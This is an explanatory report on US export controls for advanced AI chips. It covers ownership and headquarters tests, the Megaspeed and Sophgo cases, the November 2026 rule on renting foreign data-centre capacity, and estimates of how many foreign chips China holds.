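The court's appointees are now asking whether investors would take a stake in Nexperia. According to Wingtech, the appointees proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and hold a minority stake in the rest, which outside investors would control. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation. The appointees say they are not preparing to sell a majority or divide the company, and that Wingtech has misrepresented confidential talks. TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker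 could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports that Tilger has said the two halves could still reunite, and that Wingtech should receive compensation if they do not.

The size of the stake matters because the Affiliates Rule is due to return in January. The court has taken away Wingtech's votes but says the shares still belong to Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding. The rule is based on ownership, so suspending Zhang and moving the votes would not by themselves free Nexperia from it. Only selling more than half of the company to unlisted investors would do that.

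Such a sale would settle the American problem but would not restore Nexperia's control of its Chinese plants. Nexperia still formally owns them, but Wingtech controls them and Beijing decides what they may export. Returning Nexperia to Wingtech might reunite the production chain, but the court's appointees warn that it would create "serious risks" because of export controls in several countries. Whether Nexperia can keep selling therefore depends on who owns its shares, who runs its factories, and the governments of the countries where the factories are.

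An AI chipmaker with a new foreign owner could face the same difficulty, on top of the US licence requirement. Nvidia, for example, depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Either country's government could hold up exports from its territory if it objected to the buyer, even if the US government had approved the sale of the company.

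## When the customer is registered abroad but may be run from China

Nexperia's Chinese ownership was public, but it is much harder to tell who controls some buyers of AI chips. Between 2023 and 2025 Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, acquired billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware through affiliates in Southeast Asia. At the time, Nvidia needed a licence to supply a Chinese company there but not a Singaporean one. US investigators opened a case on Megaspeed in 2024 and have announced no finding on whether it was Singaporean or Chinese.

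### What counts as a headquarters

The headquarters test of October 2023 depends on whether the recipient of an advanced chip, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster notes that China includes Hong Kong under US export controls.

The headquarters test applies only to advanced chips and closely related items, but unlike the 50% rule, it does not depend on whether an owner is listed or what percentage it holds. It therefore covers the Osaka subsidiary of a Hangzhou cloud company that BIS has never listed, which the 50% rule would not. The 50% rule, if it were in force, would cover a Dutch company half owned by a listed firm in Dubai, which falls outside the headquarters test.

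The test depends on where a company is headquartered, not where it is registered. A test based on registration would have missed Alibaba, whose parent company has its head office in Hangzhou but is registered in the Cayman Islands, like the parents of many Chinese technology companies. The headquarters test doesn't cover sales inside the United States, because they are not exports. A Chinese company's American subsidiary can therefore buy chips in California for a data centre in Virginia without an export licence.

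The wording leaves open what makes a place the headquarters. It could be the address on the company's website, the office where the managers work or the city where the owners make decisions. In Hertz v. Friend (2010), the US Supreme Court faced a similar question about which state a company belongs to when someone sues it. The court chose the "nerve center", the place from which senior officers direct and control the business, and added that an office used only for board meetings would not count. This test suits a rule meant to look beyond registered addresses, though the decision does not bind BIS.

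Even on that reading, many kinds of ties to China don't make a company Chinese. A firm that Chinese engineers founded and now manage from Singapore is Singaporean. A Chinese bank that lends to it is not its parent, and neither is a Chinese investor with a small stake. Its customers' nationality doesn't matter under this test either, although since November 2026 a separate rule has covered data centres that serve Chinese companies.

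The wording also leaves out individual owners, because it refers to an ultimate parent *company*. If a businessman in Shanghai owns a Singaporean firm outright, the firm has no Chinese parent company, so its status depends on where it is run from.

A Chinese company can therefore fall outside the test by moving. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) describes "Singapore-washing", in which Chinese firms move to Singapore to reduce their risk from tensions between China and the United States. Some firms move their actual operations. In 2025 Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore and laid off most of its other staff in China. Others may only rent an address in Singapore and leave their managers in Shanghai, and an exporter who checks the company register may not see the difference.

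### From 7Road to Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of the Chinese group 7Road. Bloomberg called the group a gaming enterprise, while the US senator Tom Cotton (2025) called it a government-owned cloud company in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, uses corporate records to trace connections to past Chinese state investment. Past investment alone would not bring a company under the headquarters test today.

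In March 2023 the company took its present name and a firm called Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became managing director that month and left the post in November 2023. Swiftdata, a Singaporean company only weeks old, became Megaspeed's sole shareholder that November, according to *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026).

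*Megaspeed's megafast money* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) cites Hong Kong media reports of Singaporean records showing that Megaspeed had assets of only $75 in 2022. Its assets reached $32.9 million by the end of 2023 and almost $3 billion a year later. Its revenue rose from almost nothing to $294 million in 2024. Its auditors approved the accounts without reservation.

Very little of this money came from the shareholder, Swiftdata. At the end of 2023 Megaspeed's assets exceeded its liabilities by $10 million. It lost $20 million in 2024, which would have more than wiped out that $10 million unless Swiftdata put in new capital. Its liabilities rose to almost $3 billion the same year. AsiaOne also reports that the company spent only $844,555 in cash on investment in 2024. Lenders, suppliers or customers must have financed nearly all of the growth, so the list of shareholders shows little about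 whose money was at stake.

Published figures for Megaspeed's purchases differ but are compatible, because they cover different periods. Cotton, citing a New York Times investigation, put the purchases at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in one year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $115 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, so that share would be a little under $2.3 billion. Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported through its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

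### Four ways to place one company

Megaspeed and its parent are registered in Singapore. If registration decided which export rules applied, Nvidia could have supplied Megaspeed freely until the new licence requirement of November 2026.

Majority ownership leads to the same answer, as far as public records show. Swiftdata holds all ten million shares, and BIS had not listed Swiftdata when the chips were arriving. The same Singapore citizen is the only director of both companies, but a director does not have to be an owner. Singapore requires companies to report who ultimately controls them and keeps this information in a register. The police can consult the register but the public cannot, so an American exporter has to rely on what the customer chooses to disclose.

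The headquarters test is less favourable to Megaspeed. Its official office is in the Ocean Financial Centre in Singapore's business district. Reporters found no sign of activity there in October 2025, and neighbours said in November 2026 that they had seen nobody come or go for months, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). Swiftdata's registered address belongs to an interior design firm. The firm's co-founder told Liang he had been there for more than four years and had never heard of either company, though the design firm and Swiftdata share a company secretary.

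An empty office in Singapore does not prove that Megaspeed was run from China, but Cotton also repeated the newspaper's report that its executives were mostly based in China and that its chief executive, a Singaporean, lived in Shanghai. If that is right, and if "headquarters" means the place where managers run the business, Megaspeed was a Chinese company under the rule. Every advanced chip it received after the test took effect in November 2023 would then have needed a licence, even if the chip never left Malaysia. No US authority has published a finding that Megaspeed was headquartered in China.

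Evidence suggests that the company register did not show everyone who controlled Megaspeed. Alice Huang stopped being managing director in November 2023, yet a statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department refers to her as chief executive in June 2025, 19 months later. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes her as the chief executive, the chairperson and "one of the key controllers" at that time. She lived in Hong Kong and was not based in Singapore. Singapore's police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. Her position may have been legal, because a chief executive does not need a seat on the board, but an exporter who relied on the company register would not have known about it.

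Financing is another sign of influence, though a weak one, because banks routinely hold security over the assets of companies they don't run. In June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company that Alibaba owns. Apex could claim the assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) cites corporate records showing that the pledge was still active in November 2026.

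Culper Research, an investment firm, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper had bet against Nvidia's shares and stood to gain if investors believed the allegation. The pledge shows a financial relationship between the two companies, but not how much money passed between them or whether Alibaba had any say in Megaspeed's decisions.

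### Two accusations and the replies to them

Megaspeed is suspected of having been a Chinese company all along and, separately, of sending chips on to China. If it was Chinese all along, the original sales were unlawful wherever the chips are now. Sending chips on to China would be unlawful even if Megaspeed were entirely Singaporean. Most of the official statements, and nearly all of the denials, are about whether it sent chips to China.

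The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the Justice Department. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges in November 2026 and referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

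The newspaper report behind Cotton's letter adds details that no government has confirmed. According to the report, chips reached Megaspeed through a subsidiary of Inspur, the listed Chinese server group, and US officials found some of them still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Those chips had not gone to China by then, but they were not in use in Malaysia either.

Megaspeed denies breaking any law. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the company's December 2025 statement that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had produced "no evidence of any violations". CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has since hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A new count would seem unnecessary if the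 earlier inspections had accounted for every chip.

Nvidia says the claims of diversion were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", but it has not published the investigation. Its statement is compatible with the "no sell" decision, since a supplier may drop a customer under investigation without believing it guilty. However, a check for diversion can establish only whether chips are where they should be, not where a company's managers make their decisions.

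Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the country does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally. But its police can act if a company lies to a supplier or to customs, and since February 2025 they have been investigating possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they then went elsewhere. The ministry complains that Supermicro, an American server maker whose records the police wanted, cooperated only to a limited extent, and that US authorities gave little help despite repeated requests.

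In February 2026 the police decided they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a warning for the inaccurate information and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. Malaysia is separately investigating Speedmatrix for possible diversion.

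On 23 November 2026, before any of these inquiries had ended, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The rule does not state that a diversion took place. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights.

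The listing may also be incomplete. In 2024 Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to Cheong and Liang. BIS listed only four companies outside Singapore, three under Malaysia and one under Thailand, so at least three subsidiaries remain unlisted, if they still exist. The 50% rule would cover them automatically if it returned in January.

### The customer behind the customer at TSMC

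A factory that makes chips to order has the same problem one step earlier in the supply chain. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, direct or indirect. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

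Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, put the total at more than two million dies, citing government officials. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated almost three million. Even the lower total would be enough for several of the largest training clusters of the time, if Huawei could package the dies with enough memory.

None of the ownership tests would have identified Huawei as the real buyer. Sophgo was openly Chinese, not registered abroad, and no public record shows that Huawei owned or controlled it. TSMC could lawfully make chips for an unlisted Chinese company as long as the chips stayed below the performance limits. To know whether an order was lawful, TSMC needed to know how fast the finished chip would be and who would use it, and it depended largely on its customer for that information.

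BIS first told TSMC by letter, in November 2024, to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. The general solution came in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule (a foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs). This is the rule behind the presumption that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip. Ways to overcome the presumption depend on who designed the chip:

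- **Approved designers** are more than 30 companies that BIS named, including Apple and Nvidia. A factory may accept their figures for a chip's performance.
- **Authorised designers** have their headquarters in Taiwan or a country friendly to the United States, and no Chinese parent. A factory may accept their figures too, but has to collect information about them and report it to BIS.
- **All other designers** cannot clear a chip with their own figures. The factory or a trusted packaging firm has to confirm that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor.

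Sophgo would have been in the last group, and its die would probably have exceeded the transistor limit. The die, which was used in Huawei's Ascend 910B, measures about 665 square millimetres. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on the same generation of process, has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, Sophgo's die would have about 44 billion transistors, well above the basic limit of 30 billion. TSMC would then have had to treat it as restricted, even without knowing that Huawei was involved.

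The November 2026 rule narrowed the options for clearing a chip when its designer lacks approved or authorised status. According to Morrison Foerster, the restrictions depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A design firm in Singapore with a parent in Shenzhen can therefore face stricter treatment than an independent Singapore firm with an identical chip.

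The change makes the factory responsible for working out whether a customer is run from China, the question Nvidia faced with Megaspeed. A factory is better placed to do this than a company selling servers through a distributor, which may see little more than a purchase order and a delivery address. The factory works with a designer's engineers for months before production starts, and can notice if they are all based in Shenzhen. It can still be deceived about the parent, but the presumption helps even then, because a chip the factory cannot clear remains restricted whoever ordered it.

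### Control against ownership

Megaspeed's case makes a test of control attractive, because such a test would cover any company whose decisions someone in China could direct, whether through shares, loans, a nominee director or personal influence. A buyer can quickly rearrange its shareholdings, but to escape a control test, the people in charge would have to give up their power over the business, which is what the government wants.

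"Control" is hard to define. British sanctions law covers companies that a sanctioned person owns or controls. In Mints v National Bank Trust (2023), the Court of Appeal remarked that, on the law's wording, Vladimir Putin could be said to control every company in Russia. Another judge soon read the law more narrowly, and the British government said it did not presume that Putin controlled private Russian companies. A US rule on Chinese control would raise the same dispute, because the Chinese state can put pressure on almost any company with staff, or relatives of staff, in China. Read broadly, the rule would cover Manus even after its move, but a narrow reading would require proof of instructions that people usually give in private.

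Governments apply control tests when they have the time and the powers. CFIUS uses one for foreign takeovers, but it examines one deal at a time, can demand documents and has months to decide. An exporter with a hundred orders to ship has neither the time nor those powers. Even Singapore's police, who interviewed a customer's chief executive and impounded her passport, still lacked the evidence after a year to show an offence over the declarations. An exporter can be liable for a civil penalty even for an honest mistake, so under a vague test the safe choice is to refuse any customer with a Chinese founder.

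The headquarters test is a compromise between an ownership test and a control test. It is based on how a company is run rather than who holds its shares, but it considers only location. BIS could make the test harder to evade, without adopting a full control test, by defining "headquarters" as the place where senior managers normally work. Exporters could then ask for evidence they can check, such as office leases, payroll records and the directors' countries of residence. A determined company could forge these or move a few managers to Singapore, but either would cost more than a registered address.

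BIS, rather than the exporter, now largely judges who runs a customer in the five countries it added in November 2026. Unless it had an American parent, a company like Megaspeed that set up in Malaysia would need a licence whoever ran it, and officials could use intelligence reports and foreign police records to decide whether to grant one. Genuine Malaysian companies have to wait for the same decision. In countries such as Japan and Germany, where an ordinary customer still needs no licence, the exporter has to work out where the customer is really run from.

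## Renting chips instead of buying them

The headquarters test depends on who receives a chip. A Chinese company can avoid it by leaving the chip with a foreign owner and paying to use it over a network, which is called remote access. Until recently, lawyers generally treated this as legal for any number of chips. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence for the chips if Chinese companies will rent more computing power than about 760 H100s provide.

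### How remote access works

Suppose a Malaysian company buys servers, installs them in Johor and rents them to an AI developer in Beijing. The developer's engineers log in from their offices, send their programs and data, train a model and copy it back to China. A 400-billion-parameter model that takes up 800 gigabytes can be transferred in about 11 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. The Malaysian company still owns the chips, which stay in Johor.

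Training data can take up more storage than the model. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, which would contain about 2,400 chips if each server held eight.

### Why renting seemed legal

Export controls apply when an item passes from one country or person to another, but a rented chip stays where it is. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a foreigner's remote use of software on American servers was not an export, as long as the user could not download the software and received no code,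 licence key or controlled technology.

There was already one exception. In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would use their chips to train models for Chinese companies and that those models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover Chinese companies that rented chips to train commercial chatbots.

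The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted renting indirectly. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, so officials could have set conditions before a large foreign data centre received any. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced models that developers keep private. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the replacement took 18 months. BIS's May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test was not a substitute because, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports, it did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. The November 2026 repeal also removed the control on model weights.

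The November rule also includes claims about earlier arrangements that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which it says cover advanced chips exported "for" companies headquartered in China. That could mean only chips that a Chinese company receives itself. If it also includes chips that a Malaysian operator bought to serve a Chinese tenant, some suppliers would have been breaking the law for years.

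The broad reading is hard to reconcile with the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and it would have made much of the new rule unnecessary. But the reading can still matter even if BIS never wins the argument in court, because a supplier under investigation may not want to fight the agency that issues its licences.

### What the data-centre rule requires

The rule controls the supply of chips, not the rental itself. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The requirement applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, whoever owns them. The export regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't protect itself by choosing not to ask.

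BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy for Chinese buyers abroad. For example, a Chinese company that wants to buy 5,000 H100s for its own data centre in Japan faces a presumption of denial, but a Japanese company can apply to buy the same chips and rent them to that Chinese company without facing that presumption.

Computing power counts as significant if the combined TPP of the chips is more than 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824:

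12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

A data centre can therefore provide up to 758 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the limit. For the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the limit is about 333 chips. Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and at most four of those racks would stay under the limit.

The Diffusion Rule would have been looser for small buyers in most countries. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception that let each buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, equivalent to 1,700 H100s. Companies headquartered in China could not use that exception, whereas the new threshold applies to what Chinese companies may rent.

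The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay below it just by spreading its chips over several buildings. There is also no de minimis allowance, so putting the chips in a foreign-made server does not exempt them from the controls.

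The licence requirement continues after delivery. If a data centre in Germany buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and later rents them to a company in Shenzhen, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat to future chip supplies suggests that BIS may doubt its power to forbid the use of chips already installed. Congress is considering a more direct power in the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed.

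### Licences for five more countries

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whether or not Chinese customers are involved. For example, a Brazilian hospital group that wants advanced chips for its own research now needs a licence.

According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exemption for companies with an American parent requires monthly reports from the exporter. The exemption does not apply to the data-centre rule. An American cloud company in Johor can receive chips for Malaysian customers without a licence, but its supplier needs a licence if the supplier knows that Chinese customers will rent more than the threshold.

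A data-centre operator could respond to the new requirement by moving its next project to Vietnam or the Philippines. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the five, and the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls for governments that tolerate evasion. The Bureau's threats are meant to discourage other countries from accepting such projects.

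### What Chinese companies rent

Malaysia is the best-documented location. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware owned by Aolani Cloud. ByteDance also reportedly accounts for nearly 70% of the business of DayOne, another data-centre company. Alibaba was planning to use Nvidia servers at a site in Senawang, south of Kuala Lumpur, with backing from the American investment firm BlackRock.

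The sums suggest clusters far above the new threshold. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, infers from trade data that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) interprets as the price of AI servers. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips. The number at Aolani is probably lower, since networking and other equipment also cost money, but even 5,000 chips would be 15 times the limit for the B200.

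Parekh cites a former Biden administration official who puts the value of AI chips imported by Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in 2026 at about $80 billion. That is at best an upper limit on what Chinese companies could rent there, because local and American companies use part of that supply and some of the chips may have been shipped elsewhere.

In August 2026, the US government was still trying to understand Chinese companies' use of rented chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the government's review to Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In November, before the rule came out, some Chinese companies tried to reserve foreign computing capacity while they still could. *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that this account depends on three unnamed people, who said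 one large Chinese cloud provider had discussed such a reservation internally.

### The first weeks of the rule

Suppliers reacted before BIS had time to decide many licence applications. Nvidia told the companies that build its AI servers to stop deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to the South Korean newspaper Chosun Biz, whose report Nanos and colleagues repeat. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not fill even existing orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to resell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused lending to related projects.

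AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the firm's estimate that customers and operators have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule. This figure may overstate China's loss of computing power, because delayed projects may go ahead once BIS grants licences, and the requirement for the five countries also holds up chips for customers with no Chinese connection.

SemiAnalysis makes two larger claims about chips that physically went to China. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there, and that public trade statistics for 2026 show at least $11 billion of suspect shipments. They exclude chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies use remotely, so the 2026 trade figure does not measure renting. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind both claims.

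### Nvidia's checks on its customers

Nvidia began limiting chip rentals before the government did. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that the company told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Parekh adds that the cap on Chinese customers has varied between 30% and 49%, and that Nvidia also asked providers to remove Chinese managers and investors.

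A percentage cap does little to limit a large provider. A provider with 10,000 H100s could comply with the cap while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, which is more than six times the number the new rule allows without a licence. It could also raise its limit by finding more non-Chinese customers.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a broader compliance programme that covers how customers deploy and access its products as well as how it sells them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to start testifying before Congress the next day (ABC News, *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance*, 2026). The company is creating posts for a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security, all three reporting to Huang (Morales, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export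 Controls Compliance programs*, 2026).

New cloud providers outside the United States will have to use a security tool, and Nvidia will inspect sites after delivery. AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026) also reports that Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, runs on more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. Inspections can confirm that the chips are still in Johor, but they reveal little about who is using them. To find that out, Nvidia would need to see the operator's contracts and login records, and to know who is behind each customer.

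### Ways around the threshold

A Chinese company could stay just below the limit by renting 758 H100s. The 400-billion-parameter model would take nearly four years to train on them, so the threshold restricts very large runs, but smaller ones remain possible. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which has the same processor as the H100. A cluster of 758 H100s could do that in about five months. The threshold applies to a cluster's speed, so a customer can make up for a smaller cluster by renting it for longer.

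The limit's effect may depend on whether it applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all those in one data centre together. If ten customers each rent 100 H100s, each is far below the limit, but their combined total exceeds it. Wiley describes the threshold as computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". A cautious operator would count its Chinese customers' chips together until BIS clarifies the point. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027.

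A single Chinese company could also rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, for 7,500 in all, but it would be hard to train one large model on them. If the sites had to exchange 800 gigabytes after each of a million training steps, the transfers alone would take about 20 years at 10 gigabits a second. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained much smaller models with an exchange only every 500 steps. That would cut the transfer time to about two weeks, though the method may not work as well at this size.

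Many jobs don't require the sites to work together. The company could test different model designs at each site, or use all ten to answer its customers' questions. If it linked the sites to train one model, they might count as linked data centres, but each provider would see only its own 750 chips and might not know that a licence was necessary.

Using a non-Chinese reseller is, in principle, a weaker way around the rule, because the rule covers computing power provided indirectly. This would include a German data centre that rents 5,000 H100s to a Japanese firm, which then passes the access on to a company in Shanghai. Data centres and chip exporters also have to investigate their customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country indirectly owns or controls them. But the German operator may know only the Japanese firm, and a longer chain of resellers makes the last customer harder to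 identify.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems is also difficult to check. ByteDance needs large numbers of chips to choose videos for its users, and it can use the same chips to train language models. The data-centre operator would have to know which programs ByteDance was running to tell whether the exemption still applied.

The simplest route is a data centre inside the United States, where chip sales are not exports. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may build one and use it from abroad.

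### Renting under licence

Supporters of allowing some renting argue that it gives the United States more control than a sale. An operator can cut off a customer in an afternoon, whereas chips in Shenzhen would keep working for years after US policy changed. The operator also knows how many chips the customer uses, and a licence could require it to keep records and exclude military users. The rent goes to companies outside China, part of it reaches Nvidia, and Chinese developers keep writing software for American chips instead of Huawei's. An Nvidia representative told the Wall Street Journal that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide".

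Critics reply that an operator that cancels the contract after a training run cannot recover the model, which is the most valuable result and may already be in Beijing. The operator can measure electricity use and network traffic, but it may not be able to tell a model for customer service from one for cyber-espionage, particularly if the customer encrypts its data. Before November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent Blackwell chips that the US government had never approved for sale to China.

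Renting is therefore easier to control when a customer uses the chips to run a finished model than when it trains a new one. A chatbot with millions of users needs chips every day, so losing access would affect it at once. The government has to decide whether to allow training before the run starts, so a licence is useful only if the application says what the customer intends to train and someone checks. Revoking access also hurts countries that the United States wants as partners. An operator in Malaysia that loses its main Chinese tenant still has to repay the loans it took out to buy the chips.

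## How many foreign chips China has obtained

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia gains computing power without adding to the stock of chips in China. The controls aimed at that stock first, and the claim that they slow Chinese AI depends on three premises:

1. The controls reduce China's supply of foreign chips.
2. Chinese-made chips do not make up the loss.
3. Having less compute slows Chinese AI.

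The argument fails if any of its premises is false. The first depends on whether China has fewer foreign chips than it would have bought without the controls. Evidence that China still gets foreign chips, or that the US government has stopped some sales, isn't enough to settle this.

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count would mislead. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, therefore counts them in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. An H200 counts as 1, a B200 as about 2.3, an A800 as 0.32 and an H20 as 0.15. The unit doesn't account for memory, so it understates how useful the H20 is for running trained models.

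### Legal sales until April 2025

Nvidia has not published how many A800s and H800s it sold to China. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion for that year, and $4 billion worth of chips for 2024. The October 2023 rule took effect before the 2024 orders were due.

Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate. In November 2023 the company told investors that China and the other countries affected by the export controls had generated 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. That revenue was about $29 billion in the nine months to October, so customers in these countries spent $6 billion to $7 billion. An A800 cost about $10,000 and an H800 perhaps $30,000, or around $30,000 per H100-equivalent for either chip. The money would have bought roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer if customers spent much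 of it on networking equipment.

Sales of the H20 are easier to estimate. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts them at almost $18 billion from the chip's introduction in 2024 to its ban in April 2025. That was about 1.5 million chips, equivalent to only 220,000 H100s. Chinese buyers therefore paid more than $80,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly three times the price of an actual H100.

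Nvidia's revenue from China rose under the controls, from $10.3 billion in the financial year ending January 2024 to $17.1 billion the following year. Revenue alone is a poor measure of the controls' effect, because Chinese customers were getting far less computing power per dollar.

Those revenue figures also don't reliably show where chips went. In its accounts for the year to January 2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to the country where it sent the bill. Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2%, because many customers centralise their invoicing there. If a Taiwanese company builds servers for a customer in Hangzhou, the sale can appear under Taiwan. Nvidia can also bill a company in China for chips that go to that company's data centre abroad. The China figure may therefore be too low or too high.

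### Beijing's restrictions

Nvidia's revenue from China fell after the H20 ban, from $5.5 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $2.8 billion in the next. The US government soon agreed to license the H20 again, but at the end of July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged security risks, and Chinese officials pressed companies to avoid it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October. In September the regulator also told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip that needed no US licence.

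Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly halted production to wait for Beijing's import approvals, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Later that month Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said production would restart because the company had secured approvals. But *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November.

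That estimate may be too low. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter. At the price of about $27,000 per H200 that Reuters had reported for Chinese customers, that would be nearly 90,000 chips. Both figures are well below the number Nvidia had ready to sell in March. So since the summer of 2025, Beijing has kept out many chips that Washington would have allowed.

### How smuggled chips reach China

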